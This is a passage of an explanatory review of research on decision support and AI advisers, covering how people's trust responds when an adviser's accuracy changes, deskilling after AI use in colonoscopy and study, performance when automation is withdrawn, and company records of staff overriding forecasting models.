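*How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) reports that earlier experiments with decision support systems (DSSs) gave mixed results. Of the eleven that Sharda and colleagues reviewed, six found better performance with a DSS, four found no difference and one found worse performance. The paper's own survey includes a 1979 experiment by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin in which people set an advertising budget over several periods, and advertising in one period affected sales in later ones. They made better decisions before they had the DSS than after. In 1982, McIntyre tested a similar task without this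 carry-over, and people with a DSS earned higher and steadier profits.

Carry-over is a plausible explanation because both systems relied on users' estimates of how sales respond to advertising, and that response is hard to see when it is spread over several periods. It may not be the whole explanation, since the two experiments used different systems.

### A test of the 1971 grid

Gorry and Morton's grid implies that operational control needs detailed, accurate and current figures, mostly from inside the firm, while strategic planning can use rougher and more aggregated ones, often from outside. *An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (Kirs and colleagues, 1989) tested this in a laboratory with MBA students. It found firm support for the claim that information needs differ by type of system, in the direction the grid predicts. How well the students told the attributes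 of information apart also depended on how the experimenters presented the material and on field dependency, which is how strongly context affects what a person perceives.

This supports using the grid to sort systems. It does not test whether structured decisions become unstructured, or the reverse, because the students judged information needs at only one point in time.

Kirs and colleagues also did not test whether support helps more in some rows than in others. A 1992 survey by Guimaraes, Igbaria and Lu comes closer. According to Lilien and colleagues, it linked DSS success to more structured and less difficult tasks, and to operational rather than strategic use. Gorry and Morton had instead hoped that support would help most in the less structured rows. However, the survey measured success by users' satisfaction and perceived benefits, which later experiments showed to be poor guides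 to actual benefit.

### Past cases and statistical models in credit forecasts

In the most informative experiment on predictability, Hoch and Schkade (1996, *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems*) asked people to forecast credit ratings. They observed that forecasters often search their experience for a similar situation and then adjust its outcome slightly. This strategy is appealing because it requires a good memory but no theory of what drives the result.

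A small calculation shows when it goes wrong. Suppose the filter shop wants to forecast sales for a week-long promotion. Known factors, such as the discount and the season, make sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 filters. Chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 filters in a predictable market and 15 in an unpredictable one. The buyer finds an old promotion with exactly the same discount and season, and copies its sales figure. That figure includes the luck of the old week, and the new week will have luck of its own. If σ² is the variance due to chance, then

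expected squared error of copying one case = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

A statistical model that has correctly estimated the effects of discount and season has an expected squared error of only σ². Taking square roots gives the typical error in filters:

| Forecast | Predictable market | Unpredictable market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical model | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Copy one matching case | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Always predict the average | 11.2 | 18.0 |

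In the predictable market, copying the old promotion is only about two filters worse than using the model, and much better than ignoring the known factors. In the unpredictable market, the buyer would do better to ignore the old promotion and always predict the average. Copying and predicting the average are equally accurate when chance accounts for half of the total variance. Averaging nine matching cases instead of copying one would cut the error in the unpredictable market from 21.2 to 15.8, but someone who looks for the single best match loses this benefit.

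Hoch and Schkade's own theoretical model also implied that the strategy does reasonably well in highly predictable environments and quite poorly in less predictable ones. They then tested two aids. One was a simple linear model, which adds up the known factors with fixed weights. The other was a computerised database that helped people find similar past cases. Participants had one aid, both or neither.

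In the more predictable environment, people with aids did somewhat better than people without, but the difference was not significant. In the less predictable one, as Lilien and colleagues summarise the results, people who had only the database did significantly worse than people who had only the model, and also significantly worse than people with no aid at all. The database made it easier to do what people were already inclined to do, which was the wrong thing in that environment. People with both aids did best. A likely reason is that past cases can reveal something a linear model leaves out, while the model keeps one odd case from dominating the forecast. (Hoch had earlier studied the same kind of combination in company forecasts with Robert Blattberg.)

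This matters when a shop withdraws a delegation, because an archive of past cases is an obvious aid to give the buyer who takes over from the system. If the shop withdrew it because demand had become erratic, the buyer may do worse with only the archive than with no help.

The experiment also shows why poor predictability differs from a lack of structure. A known procedure, the linear model, was available in both environments, but even the best procedure makes large errors when outcomes are noisy. People who take over from it may make larger ones.

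Hoch and Schkade compared a more predictable environment with a less predictable one, but did not study what happens when one changes into the other. After concept drift, the archive and the model would both describe a relation that no longer holds, and having both might only make people more confident in the wrong forecast.

### Good systems that users and experts fail to recognise

Organisations may not be able to rely on users to notice when a system stops helping, because many users in the experiment by Lilien and colleagues failed to notice when a system was helping them.

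Lilien and colleagues gave 112 MBA students, working in pairs, two marketing problems that real companies had faced. In one, the electrical firm ABB had to pick 20 of 88 customers for extra marketing. In the other, the drug company Syntex had to set the size of its sales force and divide it among seven products. Every team had the same data in a spreadsheet, and half the teams on each problem also had the decision model the company had used. The researchers used the market results the companies later recorded to estimate what each team's plan would have earned.

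| Plan | ABB: extra sales | Syntex: profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's existing policy | $4.9 million | $241.1 million |
| Teams with a spreadsheet only | $3.2 million | $252.9 million |
| Teams with the model | $5.1 million | $267.6 million |
| Best possible plan | $6.9 million | $276.4 million |

The models improved the decisions, but ABB teams with the model were not significantly more satisfied with their plans than teams without it (4.01 against 3.86 on a five-point scale), and they felt they had learned slightly less. Syntex teams with the model were more satisfied (3.39 against 2.91). Three senior academics rated the written recommendations without knowing which teams had used a model, and detected no difference on either problem. Their ratings depended mostly on the length of the report. *DSS Effectiveness in Marketing Resource Allocation Decisions*, the version published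 in 2004, treats these judges as stand-ins for top management, which also tends to see only the finished recommendation.

Lilien and colleagues suspect that the Syntex users were more satisfied because their model displayed the expected profit from each plan, while the ABB model gave no such feedback. This is a concern for anyone who uses satisfaction to decide when a review is needed. The expected profit came from the model itself, so a model of a market that no longer exists would keep displaying attractive figures, and its users might well remain satisfied.

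Two older experiments in their survey suggest the same thing. Van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga gave people systems that predicted sales and market share with either more or less precision. The more precise system led to higher profits, but users did not rate it as significantly more useful or feel more confident with it. Davis and Kottemann found that people who tried out "what-if" scenarios in production planning perceived nonexistent improvements and missed large, real differences. User complaints may still be worth investigating, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works well.

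In the ABB figures, teams with only a spreadsheet did much worse than the old policy of picking the twenty biggest customers, and teams with the model did only slightly better than that policy. When an organisation stops using a system for a decision, a crude rule may therefore work better than a capable person with plenty of data and ninety minutes to decide.

### How people respond when an adviser's accuracy changes

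All the systems so far kept the same quality throughout. In newer experiments, an adviser gets worse partway through, sometimes abruptly.

The sharpest change was in a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, whose data Liu (2026) reanalysed in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In each of 30 trials, participants proposed a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the advice's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. In the ten trials before the change, 69.6% of the group's final choices were good. In the next five trials, the share fell to 20.8%, about what they would have achieved by copying every recommendation. It rose to 32.8% in the last five.

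The participants' own first proposals showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline. Participants were adjusting, but ten trials were far too few for most of them to recover. Of the 48 people whose earlier performance was good enough to serve as a baseline, only four (8.3%) got back to 90% of it.

A slower decline was harder to notice. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), 131 people classified 216 images with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% for one block each, and then 90% again. People's reported trust in the advice barely changed after the first drop and fell clearly only at the end of the third bad block, after 72 images with less accurate advice. The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, but its results and discussion describe a fall in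 trust, so the behavioural results are safer evidence. Over the whole experiment, people accepted 86% of correct advice and 45% of incorrect advice.

Once the advice was good again, people performed as well with it as they had before, but they still reported trusting it less. An organisation that waits for its staff to regain trust before delegating a decision again may therefore wait longer than it needs to.

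Peters and Scharlau also told half the participants to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice. This instruction did not improve performance. It reduced the harm from wrong advice slightly, if at all, and participants gained less from correct advice.

Trust barely changed in two experiments where accuracy changed even more gradually. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with help from a system whose accuracy rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% in ten-point steps. Trust stayed flat in both groups over 300 trials, but behaviour changed slightly. When the system disagreed with someone's first answer, how often they switched to its answer changed by only two or three percentage points per step. The direction of this trend differed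 significantly between the two groups, although neither trend was significant on its own.

One possible explanation is that participants did not find out the right answers. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) therefore reports a similar experiment in which 80 people saw the correct answer after every trial. Their trust still did not follow the system's accuracy. People who began with a reliable system trusted it more throughout, and their own performance fell as it got worse. This is a problem for delegation because a system normally starts work just after it has passed a test, when its users have the best reasons to trust it.

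Feedback can greatly help people tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. With feedback, people followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed helpful chatbots 38% of the time and always-wrong ones 48% of the time. People tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The chatbots' accuracy differed between groups but did not change over time, so the experiment shows how people learn about a new adviser rather than how they revise their view of a familiar one.

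Many people do not change their stated view of an AI even after feedback on its performance. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then estimated its future accuracy. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of trials. When it did change, the average change was nearly as large as Bayes' rule would suggest. People were more likely to change their estimate after a more surprising result. Some of the unchanged answers may reflect rounding, or small shifts that people did not bother to report. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test system for tracking trust while people use an AI, reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Measured trust did not change in 16 of 25 cases where the AI's performance worsened, and this happened with both experts and non-experts.

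How fast people adjust varies across these experiments. After a drastic change, people begin to change their behaviour within five to ten cases, but most remain far from their old performance. When the change is gradual, their trust may take dozens of cases to shift, or may not shift at all. For the filter shop, a delay of 72 orders would cost about $500.

A real supervisor is likely to be even slower. Everyone in these experiments looked at each recommendation, whereas delegation is meant to spare people from doing so. The shop's buyer may also learn only weeks later whether an order was right. An organisation that relies on people to notice a change therefore needs at least to show them outcomes, and should not expect a general warning to be an adequate substitute.

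### Students, short games and the state of DSS research

How far these results apply to companies depends partly on who took part. Lilien and colleagues used MBA students because undergraduates in a pilot test lacked the background and the researchers could not find enough executives with similar experience. The students had no career at stake and knew none of the customers or products.

Experience may reduce the harm from bad advice. Liu also reanalysed two studies in which AI advice was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of non-experts judging art from 51% to 34%, and that of dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years' experience from 51% to 44%. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference to experience, but experiments with students and online workers may overstate how readily specialists would follow a failing system. In the art study, the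 people who best resisted wrong advice also tended to gain less from correct advice.

The wider literature does little to fill the gaps. *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research* (Arnott and Pervan, 2005) examined 1,020 articles published in 14 journals between 1990 and 2003 and concluded that the field faced "a crisis of relevance". About two-thirds of the articles were empirical, a higher share than in information-systems research generally. But almost half made no use of research on human judgement and decision-making, and the articles poorly identified the systems' users and clients. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a result applies to a trainee or an experienced manager.

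Their follow-up, *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research Revisited* (2014), extended the sample to 1,466 articles up to 2010. The articles had become more relevant to managers and made better use of research on judgement, but their research designs had not become more rigorous. Almost half of the articles from the last seven years of the sample were design science, in which researchers build a system and evaluate it. Such work can show that a system is feasible, but it often doesn't show whether people would have decided just as well without it, and the break-even rule depends on that comparison.

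The field also offers little on the least structured problems. Gorry and Morton included unstructured decisions in the scope of DSS, but a 1978 book by Keen and Scott Morton narrowed that scope to semi-structured decisions. Arnott and Pervan report that the narrower scope survived.

From the 1970s, researchers on decision support systems (DSS) argued that a system should evolve with its user through repeated cycles of design and use. In the experiments on changing advisers, however, participants could ignore the advice but could not repair the system, replace it or ask anyone to suspend it. Their slow adjustment therefore shows how individuals cope with a failing system that stays in place. An organisation can repair, replace or suspend a system, provided that someone there has the authority to do so and evidence other than the users' own impressions.

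## How people perform when the aid is taken away

Suspending a failing system helps only if the fallback (the person, team or simple rule that takes over) does better than the system would have. People who take over after working with a system may do worse than people who never had one, who make up the comparison groups in most experiments on decision aids.

In *Effectiveness of decision support systems*, Barr and Sharda (1997), who had both worked on the eight-week business game, gave a DSS to some decision makers and took it away from others. They wanted to find out whether a DSS improves decisions because people learn from it, which they called a development effect, or because it does part of the work for them, which they called a reliance effect.

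Suppose the cost per order at the filter shop is $5 when buyers work alone and $3 when they use a decision support system (DSS). If the cost stays at $3 after the shop removes the DSS, the buyers have learned something they can use without it. If it returns to $5, they were relying on the DSS, and a cost above $5 would suggest that using it had made them worse. A second group that receives the DSS when the first group loses it provides a check, because an easier or harder market would affect both groups. Barr and Sharda concluded that the gains from a DSS may come from reliance, so good work with a system doesn't show that staff have learned to do what it does.

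Going back to $5 would be no worse than the break-even rule assumed, but the fallback may also have deteriorated. Buyers may have lost the skill of ordering, or may still have it but not know which orders are open and why. The company may have too few buyers left, or may no longer collect the data they need. Practice can restore buyers' skill and a briefing can update them on the current case, but neither replaces missing staff.

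### Taking over from automation that fails

Researchers have studied how people perform when they suddenly have to take over from automation since the 1970s, often in simulated flight or process control. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a system does more within one stage of the work or takes on a later stage. For the shop, the stages would be collecting sales figures, forecasting demand, choosing an order and placing it.

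The experiments measured performance so differently that the meta-analysis compared only rankings. Its statistic, Kendall's tau, is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no trend.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
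| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation failed. With more automation, awareness was lower in five experiments, higher in two and no different in four.

The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments where the less automated system only supplied or analysed information and the more automated one also selected actions. This difference is close to the one between decision support and delegation. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, although the second figure comes from only two of the six. The meta-analysis did not conclude that a medium degree of automation is best, because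 every increase seemed to bring some extra risk. It advised organisations with serious concerns about manual takeover to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

These correlations show how consistent the direction of the effect was, not how much performance fell. Most of the experiments used students, who had little long-standing skill to lose, so poor awareness of the situation is a more likely explanation than lost skill. An organisation that chooses to withdraw a system can reduce that problem by picking the moment and briefing the people who take over, but it cannot do this in an emergency shutdown.

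Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should derive design principles from what they observe in complex workplaces. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model, which he had helped develop as a co-author of the meta-analysis. He argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could answer some of the doubts about using it in design.

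### Endoscopists before and after AI

Evidence on experienced professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

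Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres during about three months before and three months after AI was introduced in late 2021. The AI was then on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

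The drop occurred at all four centres. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that its appearance in several centres and among most of the endoscopists pointed to a real change in behaviour. But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but could not account for unrecorded differences. The reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of the patients.

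Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that fatigue or lack of time could explain the drop in detection. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, or had merely changed their habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that detection of advanced growths did not decline significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

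The examinations with AI raise the same difficulty. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, less often than they had without AI a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed. The doctors may also have become worse at finding adenomas, with the AI making up only part of the loss. After adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents.

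A Norwegian trial came closer to testing the withdrawal of AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

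| Doctors and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first period and the last, but this does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty interval includes rates as low as about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had more than a year to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period.

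Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), makes this explanation less convincing. One hospital put AI in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Overall, the evidence does not establish that AI damages experienced endoscopists' skill, but it gives hospitals reason to measure unaided performance separately.

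### Working with generative AI and then without it

Randomised experiments with chatbots avoid the problem of changing patients. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, then faced three more after the chatbot was removed without warning. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked unaided throughout.

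Part of that gap may be an artefact of how participants were screened. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, the researchers screened everyone with an unaided pretest instead. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found worse performance after AI help.

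In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who had not used it. People chose how to use the chatbot, so it may not have caused these differences. The unaided group had also just practised on 11 problems that the others could skip. The experiment therefore shows what people lose by missing practice, but not how quickly an experienced buyer forgets how to order filters.

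A classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal. As *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises it, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Those with access did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

Some students learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI averaged 63.5%, against 56.3% for the others, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gap was 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Cheating on the first test may account for about a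 fifth of the immediate gain, but nobody broke the rules in the second session.

The AI in this experiment mostly explained things, and only 9% of its users had it simply do the writing. The AI users' first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later. An essay an employee writes with AI may therefore show little about what they could write without it.

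*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a direct test of this kind of misjudgement. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help that was cheap, expensive or unavailable, and then alone again. All three groups improved, by 1.95 correct answers per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI, but the evidence that the groups differed was weak. Performance in the middle round overestimated later unaided performance by 0.22 answers per minute among people who had asked for help, and underestimated it by 0.15 among the rest.

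The overall result depends on which studies a review includes. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning, many with specially designed tutors, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, reports significant learning gains only when students still had AI during the test.

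For a company with experienced staff, workplace results matter more than school results. Few workplace results exist, but several are encouraging. Autor and colleagues tested an AI drafting assistant on patent lawyers. Junior and expert associates drafted patent sections and critiqued existing drafts, with and without AI, according to the trial's AEA RCT Registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Contractor and Reyes report that the assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but not juniors'. They also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse in a test without it.

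*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a workplace exercise that ended with paid questions that participants had to answer without AI. One question asked them to explain the root cause of the problem to their boss. According to Contractor and Reyes's summary, less educated adults kept some of their gains.

The closest case to an actual withdrawal is a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes went down. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), citing research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster during these outages than before they had it. This looks like the development effect that Barr and Sharda did not find. However, outages are brief, and they do not show how the workers would perform after months without the assistant, or with customers whose problems had changed.

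### When too few people remain

In all these studies, someone was available to do the task and had the materials for it. A company that has delegated a decision for years may have neither. Suppose a retail chain stocks 5,000 products in each of 200 shops, and each shop needs to reorder one product in 50 every day. At two minutes per order, the 20,000 daily orders would take 83 buyers eight hours. If the chain has kept ten buyers, they can handle 12% of the orders, however skilled they are.

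Such a chain can't return the whole decision to people, but it could give its buyers the most valuable or risky orders and use a simple formula for the rest. A formula needs few staff and doesn't rely on skills that people can forget. In the ABB experiment, a crude rule outperformed capable students using a spreadsheet. But a formula needs up-to-date figures for demand and delivery times. If only the AI system collects those, the chain has to keep that part of the system or collect the data separately.

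None of the experiments above measured how long an organisation needs to rebuild a team or recover missing data. A company can use arithmetic to estimate its staffing gap before it delegates. Requiring the company to name a fallback team would not reveal whether that team is large enough.

### Ways to keep a fallback usable

The most commonly proposed remedy is regular practice without the AI. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling routine work or simulation with the system switched off, and recording performance separately with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, want similar sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such practice preserves skill.

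The Polish study does not show that unaided practice preserves skill. Its doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI, so if AI caused the drop in detection, practice in nearly half the examinations did not prevent it. If the drop had another cause, the study provides no evidence of a loss for practice to prevent. A useful trial would randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work and compare their detection rates some months later.

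Changing the kind of help has better experimental support, though mainly among learners. Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor that gave teacher-written hints instead of direct solutions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that this tutor largely removed the harm in the later exam.

The timing of help may matter too. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers on a trial with about 100 law students, told the American Arbitration Association in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI from the start later did better without it than the comparison group. The blog Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also had AI, but only for final editing. The trial therefore compares two ways of using AI and does not show that either is better than having none.

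These remedies suit people who work alongside a system, but under full delegation nobody sees the hints. The automation experiments suggest keeping people involved in choosing actions, but that gives up some of the benefit of delegating. Another option is to train people on simulated failures. Earlier research found that this affects how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included it, so they don't show whether it helps people take over manually.

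Even checking whether unaided performance has declined takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs about 820 unaided examinations in each period. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 each in the three months before AI was introduced. At that rate, a single doctor would need almost five years to do 820. A hospital would have to pool its doctors' results, which could hide a decline in a few of them.

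Simulated cases with known answers could give faster results. The filter shop could ask its buyer to place orders from old sales records, then compare the resulting costs with those from the system and a simple formula. This would test the buyer's skill but not the handover or the workload. To test those too, the shop would have to let the buyer handle some live orders for a few days when mistakes are cheap to correct.

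## Company records of people overriding models

Many companies let staff override a model's recommendation in individual cases, and record both the recommendation and the final decision. Unlike most laboratory experiments, these records cover experienced people doing their own jobs, so they can show where staff still have information that a model lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that whether staff have such information is often the right question for a company considering automation. People who are less accurate than an algorithm on average may still be able to improve the best algorithm the company can deploy.

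### Broken legs

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic reason to override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because that fact is decisive but too rare for the formula to include. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) calls such "broken-leg" cues a common and sensible reason to adjust a forecast. For the filter shop, such a cue might be a burst water main that sends half the town out to buy filters.

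People see far more special circumstances that justify overriding a model than there are. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, noticed that company forecasters had a ready explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. In one of their examples, a forecaster attributes a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price rise. Customers had not stocked up before the previous year's price rise, which the forecaster attributes to high interest rates. Forecasters may also feel that they control demand just because adjusting forecasts takes skill and effort.

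Overriding a model can be worthwhile overall even when most overrides are mistakes. Suppose two of every 100 orders at the shop involve a real broken leg. The buyer spots both but also mistakenly sees broken legs in 20 of the other 98 orders, so only two of the 22 overrides are justified. If each justified override saves $100 and each mistake costs $4, the shop still gains $120. If each mistake costs $12, the shop loses $40.

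### Averaging a model's forecast with a manager's

Combining a person's forecast with the model's every time uses the person's knowledge without relying on them to choose the right cases. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*, studied five business forecasting situations involving catalogue sales of clothing and coupon redemption. In all five, a combination of model and manager did better than either alone. The combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. The simple rule they assessed for combining the forecasts gave the model and the manager equal weight.

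Blattberg and Hoch explained this by saying that a model applies the same weights every time, while managers are inconsistent but notice market changes that the model omits. To isolate the managers' intuition, they removed the part of each manager's forecast that the model's inputs could explain, and tested whether the remainder helped predict the outcome.

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the shop sells 80 filters in a week when the model predicted 92 and the buyer 74, the average of 83 is closer than either. More generally, suppose the model has a typical error of 10 filters and the buyer one of 12. If their errors are unrelated, then

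typical error of the average = √(10² + 12²) / 2 = 7.8

If the person and the model rely on the same misleading sales figures, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts has a typical error of 10.4, slightly worse than the model alone. The average is also worse than the better forecast if the other is much less accurate. When their errors are unrelated, this happens once the other's typical error is about 1.7 times as large.

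An average also gives some protection against drift, even if nobody has noticed it. If the market changes and the model's typical error doubles to 20 while the buyer's stays at 12, the error of the average rises from 7.8 to 11.7. But the buyer has to forecast every product, which is the work delegation was supposed to save.

### Adjustments to demand forecasts

Most companies let planners decide when to step in. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where planners could change the software's initial forecast. On average, the changes improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong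 direction.

Fildes and Goodwin report that planners at the same companies changed 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer. At the companies other than the one retailer, these changes reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes there were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. If these companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

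The likely reason for the difference is optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Planners tend to make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers may ask about them later. Many small changes seemed to be made mainly to show that the planner had done something. Banning upward changes would still be risky, because it would also stop a planner who sees a real surge coming.

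At the retailer, upward changes appeared to raise the error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the most likely level of demand. A company that measures the accuracy of overrides therefore has to know what its staff were trying to estimate.

Later evidence is less favourable to planners. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of the products, and upward adjustments were again more likely to make them worse. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports on 30 million forecasts by a machine-learning system for a large European grocer. Planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, and planners were again too optimistic. Better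 models may leave planners less room to improve forecasts, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

### The selection problem

Records of overrides are easy to misread because people choose which cases to override. Suppose the shop's forecasts miss by 10% on average when the buyer accepts them and by 20% when the buyer changes them. The buyer may still be improving the forecasts, despite the larger misses, by stepping in mainly in difficult weeks when the original forecast would have missed by 30%.

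For forecasts, a company can avoid this mistake by keeping the original forecast and comparing both versions with actual sales. Decisions are harder to judge because they affect what the company can observe. If a buyer drops a product, nobody finds out how well it would have sold. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), on research at the business school ESMT Berlin, describes how people's work setting can keep them from learning whether a machine decides better. Someone who keeps overriding a model therefore doesn't necessarily mistrust machines.

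Courts have the same difficulty with bail, since they can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods to address this. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. An average for the whole court would have hidden these better judges, which is a reason for companies to keep separate results for each person.

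An experiment solves the selection problem by ignoring some overrides at random. Chance then determines which overrides take effect, so a difference in results can't come from people's choice of which cases to override.

### Two field experiments at car-parts retailers

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes such an experiment, which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran with a US retailer of car parts. The retailer had a tool that recommended poorly performing products to remove from its stores. The retailer's merchants, who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' decision on each product in about 85% of stores and the tool's recommendation in the rest, which it picked at random.

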